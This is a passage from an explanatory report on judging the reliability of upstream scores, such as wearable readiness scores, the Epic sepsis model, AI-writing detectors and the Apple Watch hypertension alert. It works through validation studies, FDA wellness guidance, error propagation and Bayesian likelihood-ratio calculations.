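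Few studies have tested these scores, and the results are not encouraging. Among elite swimmers in 2023, WHOOP's Recovery score had no significant correlation with the stress and recovery the swimmers reported, although heart-rate variability alone did correlate with stress (r = −0.46). Dutch police officers often found that stress measures from their wearables, including Garmin's Body Battery, did not match how they felt. Yet wearing the device slightly improved their awareness of stress and their well-being, so a score can be useful even if it is inaccurate.

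Neither result proves the scores wrong, because a person's own sense of stress is not a reference measurement either. In *Making Sense of Wearables Data*, Altini argues that no objective reference exists for readiness, recovery or stress, and advises people to look at the body's measured responses instead. If a maker named an outcome that its score should predict, such as tomorrow's running time or an illness within a week, researchers could still check how well the score predicts it.

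### What the FDA asks of wellness products

In the United States, makers can sell these scores without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they work. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January, covers low-risk products that makers intend only for general wellness. The agency does not intend to examine whether such products are medical devices or whether they meet the rules for devices, including review before sale. It adds that being covered by this policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

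The FDA sets extra conditions for products that estimate values such as blood pressure, blood oxygen or glucose without piercing the skin. The maker must not intend them for diagnosis or treatment, or as a substitute for an authorized device, and the output must not guide specific medical action. If the product shows values that mimic those used in clinics, the maker should have validated those values, for example through its own testing or peer-reviewed literature.

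This is a fairly weak requirement. The guidance sets no maximum error or minimum number of test subjects, and it does not require the maker to publish the results. In its example of a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, the FDA makes validation a condition only for blood pressure. A readiness score does not mimic a clinical value, so the condition probably does not apply to it. In the example of an exercise tracker, the agency names inaccuracy as a risk but still classes the product as low-risk. That is reasonable if the worst result of an inaccurate score is a skipped workout, but less so once an assistant combines the score with medical records.

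Under the guidance, a product also falls outside the policy if its labelling claims clinical accuracy or refers to a specific disease or diagnostic threshold. Makers therefore have a reason to leave accuracy figures out of their marketing, so an assistant can't infer much about how the tests went when those figures are missing.

Google's Blood Pressure Trends feature produces a monthly report that may warn of high blood pressure. Google says in the small print that the feature is for general wellness and information only, not for diagnosis (Boxall, 2026, *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust them*). An assistant that tells someone they have hypertension based on the trend is using the feature for a purpose Google has ruled out.

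### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital risk scores are easier to check, because it later becomes clear whether the patient developed the condition. The best-studied example predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs fast treatment. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released the first version in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

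Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for this version. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

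Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. The researcher Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognize sepsis, which is little help if they have missed it. Singh's team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. He said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

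Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that each hospital needs to tune the model before using it. Epic also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Those patients matter, but the choice of threshold doesn't explain the model's poor performance. AUROC covers every possible threshold, and a higher one would have cut false alarms only by missing more than the 67% of cases the model already missed.

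Later studies mostly supported the Michigan result. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of the first version and got an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. But Epic's figure for its deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will get dangerously worse, was close to the pooled result (0.80 compared with 0.79). The gap was larger for its end-of-life index (0.89 compared with 0.76). So an assistant can't correct for vendor optimism by subtracting the same amount from every claimed score.

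Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. It did better than the first version everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each:

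| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

With these thresholds, a score of 30 would raise an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. The version matters just as much, because a score of 8 was above the alert threshold in the 2021 study but is well below all four thresholds for the second version. In August 2025, 95 organizations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first, so an assistant that reads "Epic sepsis score: 8" in a patient's record needs to identify which version produced it.

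### Why a score of 80 is not an 80% probability

A score from 0 to 100 often only ranks patients, even though it looks like a percentage. To turn a score of 80 into a probability, someone has to find many patients who scored about 80 and count how many had the condition. If 30 out of 100 did, a score of 80 means a 30% risk for patients like them.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, checked the second Epic model in this way at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They used 198,494 encounters and hid the scores from clinicians so that they could not influence treatment. They state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. However high they set the threshold, no more than half of the patients above it had sepsis.

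Their calibration error, calculated much like the ECE described earlier, was 0.05. This average gap of 5 percentage points was larger than the average risk, because only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis. Most patients also had low scores, so the average can hide a much larger gap among the few with high scores.

A probability also needs a clearly defined event and time window. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold. The 13% to 26% in the table covers the rest of the hospital stay. An assistant that mistakes this figure for the four-hour one could overstate the immediate danger several times over.

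A readiness score of 80 can't be a probability, because there is no event to count. An AI-writing detector's "80% AI" might be its confidence that the text as a whole is AI-written, or the share of the text it attributes to AI. The assistant has to look up which one the maker means.

### Why performance changes with the population

The simplest reason a model's alerts may be right less often in a new hospital is that the condition is rarer there. At the Michigan threshold of 14, the second Epic model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. If 41 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises about 25 correct alerts and 163 false ones, so 13% of the alerts are right. If only 18 of 1,000 had sepsis, the same error rates would give 11 correct alerts and 167 false ones, so 6% would be right.

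The error rates also change, because some groups of patients are harder to sort. An emergency department sees people with sprained ankles as well as people in septic shock, and a model can easily tell these apart. In intensive care, nearly everyone has abnormal blood tests and vital signs. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, for sepsis within eight hours. This probably helps explain why the model did well at MetroHealth despite the lowest sepsis rate, since most cases there began in the emergency department.

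If a model uses doctors' orders as inputs, its apparent skill may also come partly from what the doctors already suspect. One test of the first Epic version, which Dutta and colleagues cite, found that its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only scores from before treatment. The second version's AUROC did not fall when Dutta's team used only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

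Published results can also leave out some of the patients an assistant will be asked about. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so the accuracy figures don't apply to these early cases.

### AI-writing detectors

AI-writing detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The vendors of two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, advertise false-positive rates (the share of human texts wrongly flagged as AI-written) below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

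Independent tests on text that people clearly wrote themselves mostly support the vendors' claims. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 passages from six genres, including news, novels and résumés. Pangram's error rates were close to zero, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human texts from a public benchmark through Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any. With only 200 texts, that result is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

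The results look different for recent or lightly edited writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compares abstracts of research papers from before and after ChatGPT appeared, both in their original form and after light editing by AI:

| Abstracts | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, original | 0% | 0% |
| 2023–2025, original | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2013–2015, lightly edited by AI | 64% | 38% |
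| 2023–2025, lightly edited by AI | 80% | 49% |

The 14.9% and 8.9% are not false-positive rates, because some of the recent authors had probably used AI. Nobody knows how many, which makes it very hard to measure a detector's errors on current writing. Whether the flags on edited text are errors depends on the rule a school is enforcing. Most of them are correct if the school bans all use of AI, but they could lead to false accusations if it allows students to polish their own work with AI.

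A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which labels the reader counts as AI. GPTZero sorts text into "AI", "mixed" and "human" and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate is very low for the "AI" label but rises about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also count as AI. An assistant told only that a text was "flagged" can't tell which verdicts were counted.

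Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a check on 1,000 news articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 it had labelled human-written. GPTZero gave a different label to 118 of them. For 108 of those, Pangram's label was AI-written and GPTZero's was human-written. We can't tell which detector was right without knowing who wrote the articles, but a flag from only one detector is weaker evidence than its advertised error rate suggests.

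A clean result doesn't prove that a person wrote the text either. When Epoch AI, a research group, had language models imitate the style of particular authors, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero missed 10.1% and 10.8% of the texts, respectively. Epoch AI limited its tests to the versions available in June 2026 because makers can update detectors without notice. A teacher who runs an essay through the same product in December may be using a different model from the one Epoch AI tested.

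### What an assistant can still find out

Vendors have some good reasons to keep their models secret. A competitor could copy a published formula, and a student could rewrite an essay until it passed a published detector. Epic told Jercich that its customers have "complete transparency" into the sepsis model, and Dutta and colleagues confirm that customers can read how Epic developed the second version. Seeing the weights might not help most people much, because the second version combines many decision trees, and even an expert would struggle to predict its errors by reading the trees.

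These reasons don't justify keeping error rates secret. Researchers measured the accuracy of both Epic versions by comparing scores with outcomes, and publishing such results does not reveal the formula. Vendors could also give a version number with every score and list the model's inputs, so that users can see whether it relies on doctors' suspicions.

An assistant should first find out what outcome the score was trained to predict. The second Epic model, for example, was trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. Most readiness scores have no such outcome, so the assistant should treat them as the maker's summary of the inputs. If the assistant has last night's sleep and heart rate data, it can usually say more from those than from the score.

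The assistant should then look for tests by people outside the company, and check whether the test subjects resemble the person asking. The study of four health systems included only adults, so it is useful for an adult in an American emergency department but much less useful for a child. A detector's results on research abstracts from 2013 may not apply to a student who used a grammar tool last week.

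An assistant also needs to know the model's version and, if each hospital trains the model itself, that hospital's test results. It should check the version for wearables too, because *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* warns that updates can change how they calculate even resting heart rate. If the record doesn't show the version, an assistant can still report that a sepsis score rose from 10 to 30 overnight, provided the model stayed the same, but it has no basis for calling a score of 30 a 30% risk.

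## How input error should change a conclusion

After finding an input's error range and the version of the model behind it, an assistant still has to work out how the error affects its answer. The mathematics is mostly short, and a language model can run all of it in a few lines of code. Choosing the numbers to put in is harder and causes most mistakes.

The calculations below use the standard deviation (SD) of the errors, which is also used to calculate the limits of agreement. If errors roughly follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie within one SD of the average error.

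### Carrying errors through a calculation

Assistants often subtract one reading from another or divide by it before they answer. The international rules for what then happens to the error are in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which brings together the main international standards bodies. If a result y depends on several inputs x with independent errors, the guide's propagation formula is:

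u(y)² = Σ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² × u(xᵢ)²

Here u is the standard deviation of the error in each quantity, and ∂y/∂xᵢ is how much the result y changes when the input xᵢ changes by one unit. For a sum or a difference, these derivatives are 1 or −1, so the squared standard deviations add.

Suppose someone who wants to lose weight gives an assistant a month of data. Their watch estimates that they burn 2,500 kilocalories a day on average, and their food diary shows them eating 2,200, a deficit of 300. Assume for illustration that the errors in these monthly averages have SDs of 250 for the watch and 200 for the diary. The SD of the deficit is then √(250² + 200²) ≈ 320, which is more than the deficit itself, and the chance that this person has no deficit is about 17%. Each input had an error of roughly 10%, but the difference between them is small and has a larger error than either.

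When the errors are linked, the guide adds a term for each pair of inputs:

2 × (∂y/∂x₁) × (∂y/∂x₂) × r × u(x₁) × u(x₂)

where r is the correlation between the two errors. Sleep stages show why it matters. A watch that labels half an hour of deep sleep as light sleep is 30 minutes too low on one and 30 minutes too high on the other. If each stage has an error SD of 30 minutes and all of it comes from this swap, r is −1 and the sum of the two stages is exactly right. An assistant that assumed independent errors would give that sum an SD of 42 minutes. This is probably why the Apple Watch in the Boston sleep study could miss 43 minutes of deep sleep and still get total sleep nearly right. Errors that push two inputs the same way have the opposite effect, and make their sum less certain than the simple formula suggests.

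The formula also assumes that the result changes roughly linearly with its inputs, which isn't true when dividing by an uncertain number. Suppose the same person asks how long it will take to lose 3 kilograms. A common rule of thumb is 7,700 kilocalories per kilogram of body fat, so the answer is 23,100 / 300 = 77 days. The formula gives this an SD of 82 days and a 95% range from −84 to 238 days. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is too optimistic.

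For such cases JCGM describes Monte Carlo simulation in the guide's first supplement, also from 2008. A program draws a random value for each input from its error distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. With a deficit of 300 and an SD of 320, the weight loss takes longer than 77 days in about half the draws. These include the 17% of all draws in which the deficit is zero or negative, so the person never loses the weight. In the fastest 2.5%, it takes less than 25 days. Reporting only 77 days would leave out this range, and the person could track the loss better with bathroom scales than with either input.

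Both methods assume that the error figures are correct. Someone who regularly forgets to record 300 kilocalories of snacks has no deficit, and a calculation that treats diary errors as equally likely in either direction underestimates that possibility.

### Combining a reading with a prior

Suppose an Apple Watch shows a VO2 max of 34. In the two Dublin studies, Lambe and colleagues found that the watch read about 6 units low on average, with an SD of about 6. Correcting for the bias gives about 40, still with an SD of about 6.

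The assistant also knows something about the wearer before it sees any reading. Suppose that people of the same age, sex and activity level average 42, with an SD of 8. This prior is illustrative, and a real one would have to come from a survey of similar people. If both distributions are bell curves, the best estimate weights each number by one over its squared SD:

estimate = (40/6² + 42/8²) / (1/6² + 1/8²) = 40.7

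SD = 1 / √(1/6² + 1/8²) = 4.8

The reading gets 64% of the weight and the prior gets 36%. The estimate is about 1.2 SDs above 35, so the chance that this person's true VO2 max is below 35 is about 12%, even though the reading is below 35. Using the unrounded error from the Series 10 study (6.25 low, SD 6.11) only changes the chance to 11%.

Other choices matter much more:

| What changes | Estimate | SD | Chance of a true value below 35 |
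|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7 | 4.8 | 12% |
| The assistant ignores the watch's bias | 36.9 | 4.8 | 35% |
| The assistant ignores the prior | 40.0 | 6.0 | 20% |
| Similar people average 34 | 37.8 | 4.8 | 28% |
| Similar people resemble the Series 10 volunteers (average 51.5, SD 5.9) | 45.8 | 4.2 | Under 1% |
| The watch errs as it did for the 10 less fit volunteers (2.4 low, SD 4.6) | 37.8 | 4.0 | 24% |
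| The watch errs as it did for the 25 fittest (7.8 low, SD 6.0) | 41.9 | 4.8 | 8% |

The last two rows show that the right correction depends on how fit the wearer is, which is what the assistant is trying to find out. Lambe and colleagues call their subgroup results hypothesis-generating because the groups were small, so an assistant shouldn't pick one of them with any confidence. It can report that the chance is probably between 8% and 24%, which is still enough to rule out telling the wearer that their fitness is definitely low.

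A wrong prior does at least as much damage. A reading of 34 would most likely be wrong for one of the young, very fit volunteers in the Series 10 study, but it could easily be right for a sedentary 60-year-old. The assistant should therefore base its prior on what it knows about the person, and use a wide prior if it knows almost nothing. With a prior SD of 16 instead of 8, the reading would get 88% of the weight.

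The formula may also count the prior twice. Apple's algorithm already uses age, sex, height and weight, so the reading may include part of the prior. If so, applying the full prior would pull the estimate too far towards the average. This makes little difference in the example, because 40 and 42 are close, but the formula would raise a corrected reading of 28 to 33. That 5-point increase may be sensible, but it is too large if the watch has already pulled the reading towards the average.

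A large enough validation study would avoid the problem, because researchers could look at the distribution of laboratory results among everyone whose watch showed about 34. In a study of 28 or 35 people, very few have the same reading, so for now the assistant has to use the average bias and spread and admit that they may not fit.

Missing readings also skew the evidence. Four of the 40 people in the Series 10 study got no VO2 max estimate within a week because they didn't wear the watch or exercise enough. The published errors therefore come only from people who wore the watch and exercised enough to get an estimate. If someone's record has no VO2 max, an assistant can infer a little about how much they walk or run outdoors, but it shouldn't fill the gap with the average for their age and treat that as a measurement.

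### How much to believe a hypertension alert

Some upstream models give only a yes or a no. In September 2025 the FDA cleared the Apple Watch's hypertension notification, which warns people who may have high blood pressure without knowing it. The watch does not measure blood pressure. According to Apple (2025), its optical sensor records the pulse for 60 seconds about every two hours while the wearer sits still, and a model gives each recording a risk score. The software averages the scores from waking hours over 30 days and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold.

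Apple tested the feature on adults with no diagnosis of hypertension, who wore a watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home twice a day with an arm cuff. Of the 2,229 people who enrolled, 1,863 provided enough data. The cuff readings showed that 585 had hypertension, defined as an average of at least 130 for the upper figure or 80 for the lower one. The feature alerted 241 of the 585, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%. The summary the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter gives the same percentages.

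A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change a conclusion. It is the probability of the observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An alert reaches 41.2% of people with hypertension and 7.7% of people without it, so its likelihood ratio is 41.2 / 7.7 = 5.35. The absence of an alert has a likelihood ratio of 58.8 / 92.3 = 0.64. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* reports the same two ratios.

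Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication, with the probabilities written as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 30% prior means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. After an alert the odds are 0.43 × 5.35 = 2.3, which is a probability of 70%. After silence they are 0.43 × 0.64 = 0.27, or 21%. Counting people gives the same answer and is easier to explain to someone who has just had an alert. Out of 1,000 people like them:

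| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 124 | 54 | 178 |
| No alert | 176 | 646 | 822 |

Of the 178 people with an alert, 124 have hypertension. Of the 822 without one, 176 have it, so most people with hypertension got no alert. An alert is a good reason to check blood pressure with a cuff, but the absence of an alert is a poor reason to skip the check. The FDA's indications for the feature include a warning that the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension.

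Apple chose a threshold that keeps false alerts rare but misses more cases. This is defensible for software that runs unprompted on millions of watches, since each extra percentage point of false alerts would worry 10,000 of every million healthy users. But Apple also writes that the feature notifies "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which is generous because the figure is 41%.

#### The same alert in different people

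The 30% in the example is close to the real figure for American adults who could use the feature. In February 2026 researchers from the University of Utah, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere applied Apple's sensitivity and specificity to a national health survey. According to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, they used 3,983 participants who represented 127 million adults, and found that 69% of people with an alert and 21% of those without one would have hypertension. Results for separate groups appear in University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (2026):

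| Group | Before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

A 25-year-old who gets an alert from the watch has slightly less than a 50% chance of having hypertension. A 65-year-old who gets no alert still has about a one-in-three chance, more than twice that of the average 25-year-old before wearing the watch.

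These figures use the same likelihood ratios for everyone, but Apple's results suggest that they vary with age. After adjustment for blood pressure and other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. If the true figures for people over 60 were about 50% and 87%, which would fit those ratios, an alert would raise their probability from 45% to 76% instead of 81%. The correction is fairly small here, and the choice of prior matters more.

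Severity makes a larger difference. The alert caught 54% of people with stage 2 hypertension (an average of at least 135 over 85 in this study) but only 30% of those with the milder stage 1. Among people without hypertension, 4.7% of those with normal blood pressure got a false alert, compared with 17.2% of those whose pressure was elevated but below the cutoff of 130 over 80. The second group received 53 of the 99 false alerts. Many false alerts therefore went to people who had some reason to watch their blood pressure, though less than those with hypertension, so judging the alert by that cutoff makes it look somewhat worse than it is.

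#### When silence means nothing

The Apple Watch's hypertension feature sends no notification if it has collected too little data. If an assistant sees no alert in someone's record, the result may be reassuring, or the person may not have worn the watch or may never have turned the feature on. MacRumors' *Upgrading to Apple Watch Series 12 Could Cost You Hypertension Notifications* (2026) reports that Apple warned in September 2026 that the feature might not be available at launch on the Series 12 and Ultra 4 in some regions, because clearances were still pending. Someone who upgraded could therefore have stopped getting alerts even though their blood pressure hadn't changed.

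If the feature wasn't running, silence is equally likely with and without hypertension. Its likelihood ratio is 1 and the 30% prior stays at 30%. If the assistant thinks there is an even chance that the feature was running, the ratio is:

(0.5 × 0.588 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.923 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.83

and the probability falls only to 26%. Asking the person whether the feature is on would be better than either calculation.

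Missing data also affect the figures. Apple left 366 people out of its main analysis, mostly because they had too little watch or cuff data. Its percentages imply that this excluded about a third of the participants with the two darkest skin types, but only about 14% of the others. Among those who remained, Apple found no clinically meaningful difference by skin tone. That is reassuring for people whose watches collect enough data, but the analysis underrepresents people whose watches don't.

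The ratios will also become outdated. The FDA approved a plan that lets Apple retrain the model, change the rule for sending an alert and reduce the minimum amount of data, as long as tests show that the new version is not inferior to the first. Christoffel (2026), in *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better*, reported in August that an upgrade was under FDA review. The approved changes also include giving the model demographic data. If the alert already took age into account, the double-counting problem would return, because an assistant that started from the 45% prior for people over 60 would be using their age twice.

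### Sources of unknown reliability

The hypertension alert has a published sensitivity, but for many products nobody outside the company knows how often they are right. An assistant can still reason about such a product by listing how reliable it might be and weighting each possibility by how plausible it is.

Suppose a ring with no published validation indicates a fever. It might be a good detector that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the wearer has a fever, or a useless one that is right 50% of the time. If both are equally likely, the chance of a correct reading is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7 and the chance of a wrong one is 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3, so a wearer who had a 50% chance of fever before the reading now has a 70% chance.

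An hour later the ring flags a fever again. It is tempting to multiply by 2.3 a second time and get 5.4. But both reports come from the same ring, and if it is useless for the first report it is useless for the second. The calculation has to average over the two kinds of ring after combining the reports, not before:

- both reports right: (0.9² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.53
- both reports wrong: (0.1² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.13

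The likelihood ratio for two agreeing reports is 0.53 / 0.13 = 4.1, which raises an even chance to 80%. Treating the reports as independent would give 84%. The error in the ratio grows quickly with more reports. Five agreeing reports have a ratio of about 20, whereas raising the single-report ratio of 2.33 to the fifth power gives about 69.

5.4 would be correct for two rings from different makers if the quality of one were unrelated to the quality of the other. But makers may buy the same sensor or train on the same public data, so the right figure is probably between 4.1 and 5.4. Two apps that display the same ring's readings count as one source.

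Even 4.1 is optimistic if a good ring's errors repeat. The calculation assumes that a 90% accurate ring's errors are independent, which is rarely true of measurements taken an hour apart. A heavy duvet that warmed the finger at midnight will still be warming it at one o'clock, so a second flag adds almost nothing.

Reports are also evidence about how reliable their source is. The chance that the ring is a good one rises from 50% to 62% after two reports that agree, and falls to 26% after two that disagree about the same fever. A very implausible report also lowers that chance. If the chance of a fever was only 1% before the ring's first flag, the flag raises it to just 2.3%, but raises the chance that the ring is useless from 50% to 82%. People doubt a thermometer that reads −10 °C in a warm kitchen for the same reason, and an assistant that receives a resting heart rate of 20 from someone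 who is typing normally should first suspect the watch.

A few checks against a reference measurement are far more informative than repeated reports from the ring. If the wearer compares the ring with a thermometer ten times and it is right nine times, the chance that it is a good ring rises to about 98%, and its next report has a likelihood ratio of about 8. If it is right only seven times, the ratio is 1.7. The checks have to include some real fevers, because a ring that never reports a fever would be right every time its wearer is well.

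Describing a source by one accuracy figure has the same weakness. If silence counts as a "no", Apple's alert was right for 1,420 of 1,863 people, or 76%. An assistant told only that the alert is "76% accurate" might use a likelihood ratio of 0.76 / 0.24 = 3.2, multiplying the odds by it after an alert and dividing by it after silence. From a 30% prior, this gives 58% after an alert and 12% after silence, but the correct figures are 70% and 21%. The assistant would therefore treat an alert as weaker evidence than it is and silence as much more reassuring than it is.

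The even split between 90% and 50% is only a guess, and another assistant could reasonably start from 80% and 60%, which have the same average. One report would still have a ratio of 2.3, but two agreeing reports would have a ratio of 5.0 instead of 4.1. A repeated report adds less when the possible reliabilities are further apart.

### Why thirty nights may be little better than seven

Averaging removes random error but leaves any error that all the readings share. If one reading has random error with SD s, and the device has an uncertain bias with SD b that stays the same every night, the average of n nights has an error of:

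SD of the average = √(s²/n + b²)

Take a heart-rate-variability reading with a random error of 10 milliseconds and a shared bias of 5, both illustrative:

| Nights averaged | SD if all error were random | SD with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 365 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

After 30 nights, almost all the remaining error is bias, and another 11 months of data would reduce the error by only 0.3 milliseconds. An assistant that ignored the bias would think its 30-night average was about three times as accurate as it is. Fowler's decade of data seems overwhelming only if the same kind of bias is ignored, because averaging more low readings doesn't correct them.

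It is hard to tell how much averaging helps with a real device. The SD of 6 for VO2 max comes from one reading per person, so it combines random error with error that stays the same for each person but differs between people. If the error were all random, averaging 30 independent readings would reduce the SD to 1.1. If it all came from lasting differences between people, such as an unusually high heart rate during easy exercise, averaging 30 readings would leave the SD at 6. Without a study that tests the same people repeatedly, an assistant should assume that averaging removes only part of the error.

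Evidence on repeated errors is rare, but some exists for the hypertension alert. The FDA summary covers a two-year study that included 187 people without hypertension, each with six separate 30-day windows. If each window had an independent 7.7% chance of a false alert, only 62% of these people would have had none in all six. After adjustment for demographic differences from the main study, 86.4% had none. Most of those who got a false alert got it in the first month. So the false alerts fall largely on the same people, probably because their pulse signal has a lasting feature that the model associates with hypertension.

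A second alert for the same person is therefore much weaker evidence than the first, and the same is probably true of a second month without an alert. An assistant that multiplied the odds of hypertension by 0.64 for each of six months without an alert would reduce a 30% chance to 3%. If missed cases recur in the same people, as false alerts do, the true chance is far higher, and six months without an alert should not replace a cuff reading.

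Missing nights cause an error that averaging can't fix. Suppose someone sleeps seven hours on 24 nights and five hours on six nights of travel, when their watch records nothing because they left the charger at home. Even if every recorded night is accurate, the watch's average is seven hours, which is 24 minutes above the true average of 6.6 hours. Before describing anyone's typical sleep, an assistant should check how many nights are missing and ask what was different about them.

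### Telling a real change from noise

A constant bias does no harm in a trend. If a watch reads 6 too low in March and 6 too low in June, the difference between the two readings is right apart from random error. Each reading contributes its own random error, so the difference has an SD of √2 × s. The smallest detectable change is the difference that random error alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

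smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × s

or about 2.8 × s. With a random error of 10 milliseconds, two single nights have to differ by about 28 before the assistant can treat the difference as real. For two 30-night averages s is 1.8, and a difference of 5 is enough. The shared bias of 5 milliseconds doesn't enter the calculation, so the assistant can notice a change of 5 even though it doesn't know the level to within 5.

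A new device brings the bias back. Someone who switched from an Apple Watch Series 10 to a Pixel Watch 3 would, going by the average errors that Lambe and colleagues found, see their VO2 max rise by almost 6 units without getting any fitter. For the variability example, if the old and new devices have separate biases with an SD of 5 each, the thresholds become:

| Comparison | SD of the difference | Smallest detectable change |
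|---|---|---|
| Two single nights, same device | 14.1 | 27.7 |
| Two 30-night averages, same device | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Two 30-night averages, old and new device | 7.5 | 14.8 |
| As above, after 30 further nights wearing both | 3.7 | 7.2 |

If a user wears both the old and new devices for a month, the assistant can estimate the offset between them and subtract it, which recovers most of the lost precision. Hardly anyone will do this, so in most cases the assistant should treat readings from before and after a change of device or algorithm as separate trends.

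A bias can also change when someone keeps the same device. If the Apple Watch underestimates fit people more than unfit ones, someone who trains will see only part of their gain. In the Series 10 study, the fitter group averaged 4.3 units higher than the less fit group in the laboratory but 1.1 units lower on the watch. Those are different people, so we can't tell from the study what the watch would display for one person who got fitter. But the result is a good reason not to assume that the bias cancels until someone has tested it.

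Natural variation raises the threshold further. Heart-rate variability would differ from night to night even with a perfect sensor, and those differences count as noise when the assistant wants to know whether someone's usual level has changed. If the natural SD is 15 and the sensor's is 10, s becomes 18 for one night, and two 30-night averages have to differ by about 9 instead of 5. Nights also aren't independent. A cold can lower variability for a week, so 30 nights may contain only as much information as ten or so independent ones, and the threshold should be higher still.

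The random part of the error in VO2 max readings is unknown. If it had an SD of 3 units, two readings would have to differ by 8.3 units to indicate a real change. The SD would have to be below 1.3 to detect a rise of 3.5 units, the amount associated with a lower risk of death. A fall from 38 to 36 between two months is therefore very weak evidence of lost fitness, although the app may show it as a clear downward line.

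The 5% error rate applies to one comparison chosen in advance. If an assistant checks ten independent metrics and none has changed, it has a 40% chance of mistakenly finding a change in at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Products that send unprompted updates about new trends run this risk at every check, so they need a stricter threshold than an assistant answering one question about one metric. A limit of 0.5% per comparison reduces the chance of a false finding among ten metrics to about 5% and raises the factor of 1.96 to 2.81.

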